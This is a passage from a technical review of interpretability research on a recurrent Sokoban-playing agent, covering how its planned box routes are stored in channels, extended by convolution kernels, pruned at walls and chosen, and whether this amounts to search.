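Taufeeque and colleagues' later work on individual channels supports this explanation. They found that the network copies planned pushes into the channels for the agent's own moves, so the box plan can presumably overwrite an edit made only to the agent's direction. They also report that the agent-movement channels affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that their tests of those channels included pushes. If the earlier probe tests also included pushes, the 7.1% average covers many moments when the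 edit had little chance of working.

The number of squares edited matters too. The Cambridge group marked the whole short route as "never" at every step, and agent edits were much less effective without this. FAR.AI changed only the square that the agent or box was on, or the relevant target. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that the other squares still hold contradictory information, which may make the network malfunction.

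The definitions of success also favour the Cambridge edits. In an Agent-Shortcut level, two routes lead to a solution, and the edit only has to change which one the agent takes. On a hard level, FAR.AI's edit has to produce a specific different move, which may be useless or harmful.

The Cambridge group edited only the cell state, which FAR.AI's network doesn't need on most levels. This difference between the networks could affect how well the Cambridge method transfers. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every step, the solve rate fell by 21.3%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. But FAR.AI's probe edits changed both states, so this difference can't explain why its agent-direction edits were weak.

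A network may use a piece of information even if editing it has little effect, because the edit may miss other copies. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model's representation of its surroundings was hard to steer through a single layer, but replacing activations in every layer always changed the predicted action.

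Effective edits can also be hard to design. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked AI research agents, which had no access to the Cambridge findings, to investigate planning in a trained Sokoban agent. The research agents could generally decode similar information but struggled to use it to intervene effectively.

Researchers could test the explanation for the disagreement by repeating FAR.AI's agent-direction edits only while the agent is walking between pushes, and only to steer it onto another reasonable route to the next box. If the box plan normally overrides these edits, they should succeed much more often under these conditions. If they still fail, the disagreement probably comes from differences between the networks or in how much of the route the researchers edit.

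### What happens when the editing stops

In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box-direction edits to send the agent along an unnecessarily long route. The agent followed the edited directions for four steps. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, it switched to a shorter route. The researchers report that the agent finds a better plan in most such cases, but don't give a count.

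This suggests that the network keeps revising its plan as it plays instead of carrying out a stored plan unchanged. The edits don't alter the observation, so the network always has the information it needs to find a better route.

The agent might also recover because the edits leave most of its original plan intact. Once the edits stop, it could return to that plan without much new computation. But the board has changed after four steps, so the network would at least have to adapt the plan. A stronger test would replace the plan across the whole board with a complete but inefficient route, then stop editing and see whether the agent finds a better one.

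An edit can have a lasting effect when the alternatives are equally good, as in the level with two equal walking routes. To keep the agent on a worse route, researchers may have to keep editing, as the Cambridge group did when it marked the short route as "never" at every step. So we can't tell from those experiments whether the Cambridge agent would have recovered by itself.

The agent follows the edited box directions while they are present and can still play sensibly afterwards. This recovery also makes it less likely that the edits work only by damaging the network. Together with the results on hard levels, this is good evidence that the decoded box plan affects what the agent does.

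The edits don't show how the network produced that plan, because a network could follow an edited plan and later return to a better one whether or not it compares alternative routes.

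## Channel analysis: where the plan is stored

FAR.AI's probes read 192 numbers at each square, and an edit made with a probe could change most of them at once. The successful edits therefore showed that the plan was somewhere in those numbers, but not which ones held it. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the same DRC(3,3) one channel at a time in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which first appeared as *Interpreting learned search* (2025).

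The three layers' hidden states have 96 channels altogether, each a 10×10 sheet with one number per square.

### Labelling the channels

The team watched every channel while the agent played, guessed what each one represented, and tested the guesses. For example, channel L1H17 takes strongly negative values on squares where the agent will later push a box down. Other channels mark future moves with positive values. The sign doesn't affect the meaning, since the weights applied to a channel can reverse it.

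| Group | Channels | What an activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | A future push off this square in one direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 | A future step off this square in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next-action | 4 | The agent's next move, on every square |
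| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 channels in the first three groups "path channels". The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right, spread over all three layers. This fits the Cambridge results, where Bush and colleagues decoded box directions about equally well from any layer.

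Many channels' activations are offset from the squares they represent. For example, a channel may mark a push off one square by activating on the square above it. To measure these offsets, the FAR.AI team used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features. Five describe the present board: the agent, the floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The other twelve give future box pushes, future agent moves and the next action in each of the four directions. The team shifted the features by up to two squares along each axis and kept the shift with the smallest error.

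Only 25 of the 96 channels reportedly line up with the board. Nearly all the others are shifted one square up, left, or both. This may be because the encoder uses 4×4 kernels, which have no central square.

The regressions also test the labels. If a channel stores future moves, the features for future moves should predict its activations much better than the current board does.

| Group | Correlation using the present board | Correlation using future moves as well |
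|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent-movement and next-action | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| Combined path | 23.4% | 48.0% |
| Entity | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| Unlabelled | 15.5% | 40.3% |

Taufeeque and colleagues write that regressing on the present board alone gave correlations below 20% for all channels, which doesn't match these averages. Their contrast still holds for the box channels, where the correlation triples when the regression includes future moves. It hardly changes for the entity channels, as expected, since they mark what is already on the board.

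A correlation of 66% accounts for less than half of the variation in a channel's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the correlations as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture an activation that builds up gradually or a route that the network represents and later rejects. The combined path channels score only slightly higher than the unlabelled ones, so this test doesn't separate them clearly.

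Some of the channel labels are imprecise. The combined path group includes L2H17, which responds mainly to targets and only weakly to future box positions. Taufeeque and colleagues had listed it as a target detector in their earlier work. Their notes on other channels in the group tentatively describe L1H9 as holding alternative paths as well as the chosen one, and L1H25 as marking all possible paths to targets.

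Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels. The count of channels for box moves, agent moves and next actions ranged from 28 to 36 in these networks, compared with 38 in the main one. But this count assigns 31 of the main network's 38 channels to boxes, whereas the hand labels assign only 20. Since the agent moves in the same direction as the box it pushes, many channels could reasonably be labeled as either box or agent channels.

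### Two boxes crossing the same square

Suppose the agent will push one box right off a square and, much later, push a second box down off the same square. The box-direction probes could not represent both pushes, because their labels give only the next push off each square. The network needs to store both and keep the later one from interfering with the earlier one.

The agent stores its planned box movements in separate short-term and long-term channels. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. In one example, two boxes cross the same square, the first moving right and the second moving down. Before the first box arrives, a short-term channel for "right" and a long-term channel for "down" are both active at that square. The short-term channels for "down" become active there only after the first box has gone.

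Taufeeque and colleagues traced this hand-over in the gates of L1H17, a short-term channel for "down". The long-term channel L0H14 sends L1H17 a signal at every step. But before the push to the right, the short-term channel L0H9 sends a strong negative signal to L1H17's j gate, which controls how much new content enters the cell state. This keeps the gate nearly shut and L1H17 inactive.

After the agent pushes the first box, the new observation shows the agent and the box in their new positions. The encoder then cancels the signal for the move the agent just made, so L0H9 becomes inactive at that square. The j gate of L1H17 then opens, which lets the "down" signals from L0H14 and another channel take effect.

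The long-term channel usually fades after the hand-over to the short-term channels. For "up", however, it stays active alongside them, so the network copies the move instead of transferring it.

To check whether the short-term and long-term channels have different roles, the team measured how well each channel predicts moves at different numbers of steps ahead. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a square where the move will happen has a stronger activation than a square where it won't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The short-term box channels score above 95% for pushes in the next ten steps. The long-term channels predict later pushes more accurately, and together the two kinds predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%.

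Each score comes from a single channel, without a trained probe to combine channels, so the scores are good evidence that the moves are explicit in the activations. But a high AUC is easier to reach than a high F1 score when few squares involve a push. If the agent will push boxes down off four squares out of 100, an AUC of 95% still means that, on average, about five of the other 96 squares have a stronger activation than a square where the push will happen.

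The two kinds of channel also don't fully specify the order of pushes. If three boxes will cross a square in three different directions, the long-term channels can hold the second and third pushes, but nothing in this scheme indicates which of those two comes first.

### From the plan to a move

Suppose the agent is directly above a box that it should push down. L1H17 marks the box's square with "down". A convolution kernel copies this mark into L1H18, an agent-movement channel for "down", and shifts it up one square, to where the agent has to stand. The box plan thus provides the agent-movement channels with the agent's moves during pushes. Extension kernels similar to those for the box routes build the walking routes between pushes in these same channels.

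The agent-movement channels hold a whole path, and the four grid next-action channels, one for each direction, extract the next move from it at the agent's square. Some of their gates subtract box-movement channels from agent-movement channels, which cancels most of the path and leaves an activation where the agent is. L2H27 helps by marking the agent's position at the first tick of each step. The agent-movement channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three, and a long-term channel removes moves to the right that are still far in the future.

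By the second tick, the grid next-action channel for "down" is strongly active at the agent's square. The pool-and-inject shortcut takes the maximum of this channel over the board and passes it to every square. By the third tick, the pooled next-action channel for "down" is active across the whole board, and the output layers turn this into a move.

This is the only place where Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gates important. Replacing the gates' values with their averages at the first tick of every step lowered the solve rate by just 2.7%.

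In the pooled channels, the network has already copied its choice to every square, which also helps explain why the simple readout for larger boards could rely mostly on an average over all squares.

L2H27 marks the agent's position at the first tick and is the pooled channel for "left" at the last tick. What a channel represents can therefore depend on the tick, so giving each channel a single label is a simplification.

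### Erasing what the channels remember

A path channel might predict future moves without storing them if the network recomputed them at every step. To test for storage, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation with its memory set to zero. They then copied the resulting activations into a chosen group of channels in the playing agent. Those channels kept whatever the network could compute from the board in one step but lost anything built up over earlier steps.

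| Channels erased | Number | Loss in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |

When the random set is used to compare equal numbers of channels, erasing path channels still does about four times as much harm. The greater harm is therefore not only because there are more path channels.

The losses are relative to the agent's normal solve rate. If that rate was 76.6%, the figure reported earlier for medium levels, the agent still solved about 32% of the levels after losing the older contents of all its path channels. It could still replan at every step, building on its computation from the previous observation, and this was evidently enough to solve many levels.

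A channel can be important even if it shows only a small loss in this test. A channel that marks targets would have almost the same values after a fresh run, so erasing its history would change little. The entity channel L1H10 is vital even though it is outside the path groups. According to the team's notes, removing it changed the agent's play on 18 of 20 levels. The erasure test identifies the channels that hold long-running computation, but the network needs the others to carry it out.

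### Editing single channels

The team next changed the channels' activations to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to make. They tested this on 10,000 game steps and compared the results with those of the earlier probes.

| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
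| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The scores for the next-action channels confirm the last part of the path from plan to move, but they show little about planning because these channels carry a move the network has already chosen. The 86.3% score for the box-movement channels is more informative, since these channels represent routes and affect the output only through several other channels.

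The agent-movement score is lower because the test included pushes, when the box plan determines the agent's move.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that editing by channel label works better than editing with the probes. For boxes, the advantage is small enough that the error ranges overlap (about ±2 points for the channels and ±2.5 for the probe). The probe scores are the best-case figures from the earlier work, not the averages, which is appropriate because the channel test also accepts any alternative move. The comparison still isn't fully controlled, because the probe tests used hard levels and the channel tests probably used medium ones.

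For agent directions the gap is much larger, 53.2% against 20.7%. The team attributes it to the probes putting weight on merely correlated channels, which training a probe only to predict does not discourage. When researchers use the probe's weights for an edit, part of the change goes into activations that don't affect the move or that affect something else.

The offsets suggest one way this could happen. All three box-movement channels for "up" are offset from the board, so a probe that reads a single square misses their values for that square. On a straight upward route, the probe can still predict well from the neighbouring square's value, because the agent will push the box up from there too. An edit based on that correlation would write "up" for the wrong square.

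Researchers have found a similar mismatch in other networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) compared the features that a truth probe weighted most in a language model with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only about 12% of the features were in both groups. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation made steering much more effective and largely preserved the probes' ability to detect concepts.

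These results make the explanation plausible for Sokoban but don't confirm it there. A direct test would be to train a new probe on the path channels alone, correct for their offsets, and compare edits made with it to edits made with the old probe on the same levels.

### What the labels leave out

The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the hidden state. In their list of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as not very useful, but elsewhere they say that the activations sometimes matter and that the network appears to use them on harder levels. They suspect these channels hold rules of thumb for choosing between moves.

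The paper expresses confidence that the unlabelled channels influence the agent only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. This is weaker support than it seems, because a channel can predict almost every move and still miss the few decisions that determine whether the agent solves a hard level. Another influence would matter most in those decisions.

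The labelled channels also don't explain how the agent divides its time between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. The path channels hold the routes for both boxes, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how or when the network switches between them. They also found that moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can alter which plan the network chooses, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is best.

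## Weight analysis: how the plan is built, pruned and chosen

The routes in the path channels get longer from tick to tick, so some of the network's weights must be extending them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for these weights in the convolution kernels that connect the channels. They already knew what the channels mark, so they could read a kernel as a rule about moves. For example, a kernel from one channel for "right" to another relates pushes to the right on neighbouring squares. The weights are also the same on every level, whereas a pattern of activations may be specific to one level.

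According to the weight analysis, the network first places short route segments beside the boxes, the targets and the player. It extends these segments square by square, withdraws the ones that run into an obstacle, and lets the possible directions at each square compete until one is left.

### The first pieces of a route

The first pieces come from the encoder. FAR.AI's version applies no nonlinear function between or after its two layers, so their convolutions and the one that leads into a gate collapse into a single convolution. If E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's kernels and $U_o$ is the kernel that feeds the encoded observation into a layer's o gate, the picture x contributes

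$$U_o * (E_2 * (E_1 * x)) = A_o * x, \qquad A_o = U_o * E_2 * E_1$$

to that gate, apart from a constant and some effects at the edge of the board. Two 4×4 kernels combine into a 7×7 kernel, and the 3×3 kernel widens it to 9×9. $A_o$ therefore shows how the contents of a 9×9 window affect the gate at one square. FAR.AI's agent sees each square as one coloured pixel, so the team could tell from the weights for each colour how the gate responds to the player, a box or a target.

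In the first layer's box-movement channels, these kernels activate a few squares near each box and the player, in the direction the channel represents. Near a target, they activate squares on the opposite side. For example, a "down" channel becomes active below a box, where a downward route would continue, and above a target, where the route would arrive. L0H17, a "right" channel, is an exception because its kernel starts routes only at boxes and the player.

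The Cambridge group saw decoded routes grow backward from targets as well as forward from boxes. The encoder weights show where the backward routes in FAR.AI's network come from.

### Straight on and round corners

When the player pushes a box right, the box lands on the next square, where the player may push it right again. Some of the network's weights encode this relation in both directions. Activation for "right" on one square increases the activation for "right" on the square after it, which extends a route forward from a box, and on the square before it, which extends a route backward from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights linear plan extension kernels. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so a route going down can continue to the right.

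A simplified equation brings these parts together. Let r(s) and d(s) be the activations for "right" and "down" at square s, with positive values marking a planned push, and let $s_L$, $s_R$ and $s_U$ be the squares to the left of s, to its right and above it. Leaving out the gates, the other two directions and the fact that each direction has several channels, the next value for "right" is roughly

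$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \alpha\, r(s_L) + \beta\, r(s_R) + \tau_1\, d(s_U) + \tau_2\, d(s_R) - \omega\, d(s) + e(s)$$

The α term extends a route forward and the β term extends it backward. The τ₁ term handles a box that arrives from above and is then pushed right. The τ₂ term extends a route backward around the same kind of corner. If the plan is to push a box down off the square to the right of s, a push to the right off s would bring it there. The ω term is the inhibition between directions, and e(s) is the board's contribution, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

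The linear weights α and β are larger than the turn weights, so a route tends to go straight for as long as possible. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the network as extending routes in a straight line first, then adding turns near walls or near squares marked with another direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, meaning a model of how each action changes the game. The kernels are only part of such a model. They encode where a box lands after a push, but a push is possible only if the player can reach the square behind the box, and the weights between box channels don't encode this condition by themselves. The condition matters a great deal when the box changes direction, because the player has to walk round to another side of it.

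The clean patterns are averages over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also show the individual kernels between channels for "down", and most of these do not match the ideal pattern. The paper describes most of the exceptions as shifted copies, or copies with an extra square or two. The shifts remain even after the team corrected for the channels' offsets from the board. The average therefore shows a tendency in the weights, but only interventions can establish how much the network's play depends on it.

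### A corridor of seven squares

A toy example, not taken from the experiments, shows why it helps to build a route from both ends. Seven squares lie in a row, with a box on square 1, a target on square 7 and the player just to the left of the box. The player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. Suppose the route starts as two marks, one at square 1, next to the player, and one at square 6, next to the target, and each grows by one square per tick.

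| Ticks | Squares marked "right", growing from both ends | Squares marked "right", growing from the box alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | complete | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | complete | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | complete | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The two pieces meet after two ticks, while growth from the box alone takes five. For a route of n pushes, growth from both ends takes (n − 2)/2 ticks, rounded up, and growth from one end takes n − 1.

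The real network can advance a route by more than one square per tick because each of its three layers has its own path channels. The route can pass from a channel in one layer to a channel for the same direction in the next, advancing one square each time. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason the network has so many channels for each direction.

On a 20×20 level, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within what the text calls the first four steps. The cited figure is labelled as the first tick of the second step, which is the fourth tick overall, so "steps" may mean ticks here. If so, the routes grew by about two squares per tick, including the head start from the encoder.

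### Where growth stops

Without a stopping mechanism, the extension weights would continue a route past both ends. In the corridor, forward growth from square 6 would mark a push that moves the box off the target, and backward growth from square 1 would mark the square where the player stands.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined how the network keeps routes from extending too far in L1H13, a short-term channel for "right". They took a finished route from L0H17, another channel for "right", and applied the forward and backward extension kernels to it. The resulting route extended too far at both the box and the target. In the network, the encoder and the channels that mark targets make negative contributions there, which cancel the excess. Negative contributions also stop routes at walls.

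Stopping also keeps the plan up to date during play. After the agent makes a move, the encoder cancels that move in the plan. Without stopping, the remaining route would immediately extend back over that square.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension weights can also undo a route. In the simplified equation, the term β r($s_R$) has the same sign as the next square's value, so these weights can also carry negative values back along the route, without a separate set of weights.

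Suppose a wall occupies square 4 of the toy corridor, so the push off square 3 is illegal. The piece that starts at the box has already marked squares 1, 2 and 3 when the wall's signal makes the value at square 3 negative. The negative value reaches square 2 one tick later and square 1 a tick after that, which erases the whole piece. If there were open floor above and below square 1, a route leading down from there could now replace it. The example assumes that the negative value is strong enough to outweigh the positive mark arriving at each square from the other side.

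Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20×20 level, which they ran with the simpler readout for large boards. They labelled three decision points D1, D2 and D3. A route grows backward from the target to D1, where it could turn but continues straight up the board because the linear weights are stronger. It hits a wall at D2 and turns, continuing in L2H9, a long-term channel for "right", until it hits another wall at D3.

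The o gate of L2H9 is strongly negative at the wall squares. The negative value spreads from D3 back towards D2 and weakens the activation that had won at D1. The alternative route from D1 can then grow, and it joins the route from the box. According to the slide labels of Taufeeque and colleagues, L2H9 holds the correct route twelve ticks after it shows the dead end.

In this case, the forward kernels carry the negative value. The route grew backward from the target, so the end that failed is where a box would start, and the negative value has to travel in the direction of the pushes. In the toy corridor, the failed end is the far end, so the backward kernels carry the negative value.

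The team tested the explanation by replacing the negative activations at the wall near D3 with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the route, tried to connect the two pieces straight through the wall, and ended with an impossible plan.

They then repeated the test on 512 levels, selecting moments when a planned move's activation fell by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square had shown a negative value in the path channel. They again made the negative value positive, and counted a success if the planned move no longer weakened. This happened in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, with margins of 5.0 and 3.3 points.

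Taufeeque and colleagues expected a lower figure for the short-term channels because negative values there also contribute to the competition between directions and to rules of thumb that keep the agent from trapping boxes. The long-term channels hold pushes that are still far off, which the network would most need to revise.

The 85.1% figure is good evidence that negative values at neighbouring squares weaken planned moves, but it probably overstates their part in these cases. Replacing a negative value with a positive one also supports the planned move through the extension weights, so it could preserve a move that was weakening for some other reason. Setting the value to zero would avoid this. The figure also comes from cases that already looked like backtracking, so it doesn't measure how often the network backtracks or how often it finds a better route afterwards.

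The role of the o gate may be specific to FAR.AI's version of the network, because the o gate in the 2019 equations can't be negative. A network that follows those equations could still produce negative values, but their sign would have to come from the cell state.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler, related mechanism. The work, done at FAR.AI in February 2023, led to the Sokoban research. The author trained a recurrent convolutional network on 9×9 mazes with the correct paths as examples, then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. Positive values spread from the start and the goal, and negative values spread from the dead ends. At a junction, the spreading pauses until only one branch is still open. The junction then becomes positive if at least one of the values that have arrived is positive, and negative if all of them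 are negative.

The author inferred this procedure from the pictures, without analysing the weights. It works because these mazes have exactly one path between any two points, so once the network has filled every dead end, only the solution is left. But a Sokoban box may have several workable routes, so eliminating the bad ones doesn't determine which of the others to take.

### One direction per square

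The network settles this through weights that make the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. This inhibition is the ω term in the equation. It makes a small lead grow until one direction is left.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two directions compete, and at each tick the new activation for each is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other's old value, clipped to between 0 and 1. If the activations start at 0.52 and 0.48, they are 0.54 and 0.46 after one tick, 0.82 and 0.18 after four, and 1 and 0 after five. Without the subtraction, both would reach 1 within two ticks and stay tied.

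Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the real network. They built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down first or right first. Both routes start with similar activations, but one is slightly stronger and suppresses the other over the first two steps. When the team set the kernels between the channels for "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

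Turn weights connect the same pairs of directions, so this change may have removed them along with the inhibition. But removing them should weaken both routes, so it can't easily explain why the losing route survived. The bigger limitation is that the result comes from a single level, built to produce a tie.

The long-term channels don't take part in this competition, which is how they can keep a later push planned for the same square.

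Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how the network chooses between routes of different lengths. They built a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 squares long on the left and 7 on the right, and wrote both into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation because the linear kernels had strengthened it more. It then suppressed the shorter one. When the team left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter route.

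The network seems to favour the route that connects first, and to break ties by strength. It doesn't appear to compare lengths, but it usually picks the shorter route anyway because short routes take less time to build. Routes grow from both ends at one square per tick, so a route of 7 pushes is complete after three ticks and a route of 13 after six. The researchers had to write the routes in by hand to separate length from building time.

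The same rule would make the network slow to drop a finished route when a better one becomes available. This may be why the Cambridge agent's plan sometimes kept to its old route after the researchers opened a shortcut by removing a wall. The finished route could have suppressed the new one before that one could connect. Nobody has tested this explanation on that agent.

### Longer routes and stronger weights

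The extension mechanism may also explain why the agent fails the zig-zag levels from 16×16 upward, which Taufeeque and colleagues had found it does however many thinking steps it gets. If a route needed only time to grow, the extra steps should have helped.

When the team looked at the box-movement channels on a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, they saw the activations fade as the route got longer. The plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. A simple model shows how this could happen. If each square passes on a fraction g of its activation to the next, the activation k squares from the start is

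$$a_k = a_0\, g^k$$

With g = 0.85, for example, it falls to 20% after 10 squares, 9% after 15 and less than 1% after 30. Extra thinking time doesn't change g, so the far end of the route stays too weak to matter. Training did little to correct this, because a box is seldom far from a target on the small training boards.

The team therefore multiplied the recurrent weights, which are the kernels V and R in the layer equations, by a constant, without any retraining.

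| Level | Original weights | Multiplied by 1.2 | Multiplied by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | solved up to 15×15 | solved up to 25×25 | no result given |
| Backtracking | solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 | solved up to 40×40, according to the appendix | accounts conflict |

The paper is inconsistent about which factor let the network solve the 40×40 level. The main text gives 1.4. The appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck on the same level at 1.4, with its plan caught in a loop and the other activations changing chaotically. The correct factor is more likely 1.2, because the appendix is more detailed and includes pictures of both cases.

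The simple model can explain both outcomes. A factor of 1.2 would raise g from 0.85 to 1.02, enough for a route to keep its strength over any distance, while the tanh functions limit its growth. A factor of 1.4 would raise g to 1.19, so stray activations would grow as well, and a wrong route might become too strong for the negative values to remove. The real effect is more complicated because the gates multiply each other and changing the weights alters all of them at once. Even with the factor of 1.2, routes fade again on much larger levels.

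Taufeeque and colleagues used the extension account to diagnose the failure and then repaired it by scaling, which gives the account some practical support. But the repair was not very specific, because it strengthened every recurrent connection, including those for inhibition and for channels outside the plan. Scaling only the path channels' kernels should have been enough if those kernels were the whole problem, but it worked less well, as did scaling all the network's weights. Routes may depend on support from other channels, or the network may need to keep the balance between extension and inhibition.

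### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. The mechanism explains how a route for one box can form, fail and be replaced, but solving a Sokoban level usually depends on how the routes for four boxes fit together. Neither the channel labels nor the weights they describe explain how the network orders the boxes or switches between them.

The rules of thumb for choosing moves are also largely unknown. The agent resists edits that would make it trap a box, which suggests that it can detect such pushes, but the team has not traced in the weights how it does so. Such rules could decide the outcome of many hard levels.

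It is also unclear how the network chooses between routes far in the future. The inhibition works among the short-term channels, while the evidence for backtracking is strongest in the long-term ones. A long-term channel can drop a route that hits a wall, but these mechanisms don't explain what decides between two possible distant routes before the agent gets close.

A program containing only the parts described in a complete account would play as the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their attempt to code the network's causal structure explicitly did not work well. Two other methods, which strip a network down to the connections it needs for a task, also failed. The interventions show that extension, negative values and inhibition each affect the plan in the levels tested, but no one has shown that these parts are enough to solve 99% of ordinary levels, or even most of them.

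## Does the evidence show search?

The two groups disagree about whether the DRC agents search, and FAR.AI's account has changed. In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had not found a value attached to each plan, or a clear link between thinking time and the work that A\* does. They added that the agent might search with a different heuristic from the one in their A\* program, and that their other results fitted both search and the gradual refinement of a single plan. Bush and colleagues watched decoded plans develop and thought the process strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search.

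FAR.AI then moved closer to the Cambridge view. Its June 2025 preprint, *Interpreting learned search*, reported a transition model and a value function, two main components of a search algorithm. The ICLR 2026 version dropped "search" from the title. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and present the value function as an analogy with limits, but they still write that the network implements bidirectional search.

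In an appendix, they list four components that a search algorithm needs and argue that parts of the DRC correspond to all four. The match is closer for some than for others.

| Component | In A\* | In the DRC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Complete board positions | The present board, with future moves marked on its squares |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Weights that extend routes and stop them at obstacles |
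| Rule for what to explore next | Lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining | Many routes grow at once, usually straight on before turning |
| Value for choosing a plan | Length of the finished solution | Strength of activation, which doesn't track length |

### Are there several candidate plans?

In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans replace one another but found no sign of two plans at the same time. Their later work on path channels found that when a box had two equally good routes to a target, both were active until one suppressed the other. The earlier probes gave only one direction per square, so they could easily have missed such alternatives.

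The Cambridge agent may also hold different versions of a plan in different layers. Bush and colleagues noticed that a mistake sometimes appears briefly in one layer's otherwise correct plan. They suggest that the agent is considering a variation, but this could also be a passing error.

These candidates are much smaller than the ones A\* handles. Each position A\* explores includes the player and all four boxes, so A\* can account for how one push affects the other boxes. The DRC instead represents routes for individual boxes on the current board. Nobody has found a representation of the whole board as it would look after the agent moved the first box.

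Choosing a good route for each box is different from comparing whole plans, because the routes may not work together. If each of four boxes has two possible routes, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations of routes. If the agent can also deliver the boxes in any of 24 orders, there are 384 plans. The network can represent the eight routes and select one for each box without comparing those 384 plans.

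The agent forms routes even in levels without a player, and Bush and colleagues take this as evidence of a search whose goal is to connect boxes and targets. But no push is possible without a player, so a search through legal game positions would find no plan in these levels.

The network sometimes changes one box's route to fit another's, as when it redirects one of two boxes heading for the same target. Bush and colleagues infer from this that the network has learned that a box fills a target, but learned rules for common conflicts could also produce such adjustments. The agent that keeps swapping two boxes on one target shows that the adjustments don't always work.

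### Does the network evaluate its plans?

To look for evaluation, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's output. Probes given a whole layer's activations explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer. Probes given the activations at one square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked by eye whether the single-square probes gave different values for different plans, and found no such pattern.

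This is only weak evidence that the network doesn't evaluate plans. The critic outputs one number for the whole position, so the probe learned to predict that number from every square rather than the value of a particular route. A more direct test would be to steer the agent along each of two routes, record the returns, and train a probe to predict them from the activations on each route before the agent chooses.

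The success of the whole-layer probes doesn't show that the network evaluates plans either, because the probes probably just count planned squares. The critic may do the same, but the network doesn't feed the critic's estimate back into its recurrent layers, so the estimate can't determine which of the competing routes the network chooses.

The activations in the path channels could play this role. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state. If pushing a box in direction a moves it from square s to square s′, a Q function for the box's route would satisfy

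$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts what follows. The value of each push thus depends on the best push available after it, which lets information about the end of a route reach its beginning. The path channels work somewhat similarly. Targets produce positive activations, obstacles produce negative ones, the extension weights carry both along the route, and the stronger direction usually wins.

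However, the activations do not measure expected return. Suppose that delivering a box finishes the level, so the last push earns 11 points before the step penalty. Ignoring any walking between pushes, a route of n pushes is worth

$$11\gamma^{n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.97, a Q function would assign a value of 8.5 to a route of 7 pushes and 6.5 to a route of 13. In the route-length test, however, the longer route had the stronger activation. The network normally picks shorter routes only because they connect first.

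The competition between directions is also biased. In the main network, "down" reinforces itself through stronger weights than "right" does, which helps "down" win a tie. A Q function would give two equally good routes the same value.

The clearest sign that the network evaluates routes is that it rejects those that run into obstacles. This rules out routes that fail, but it doesn't rank the ones that work.

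### How does the network choose?

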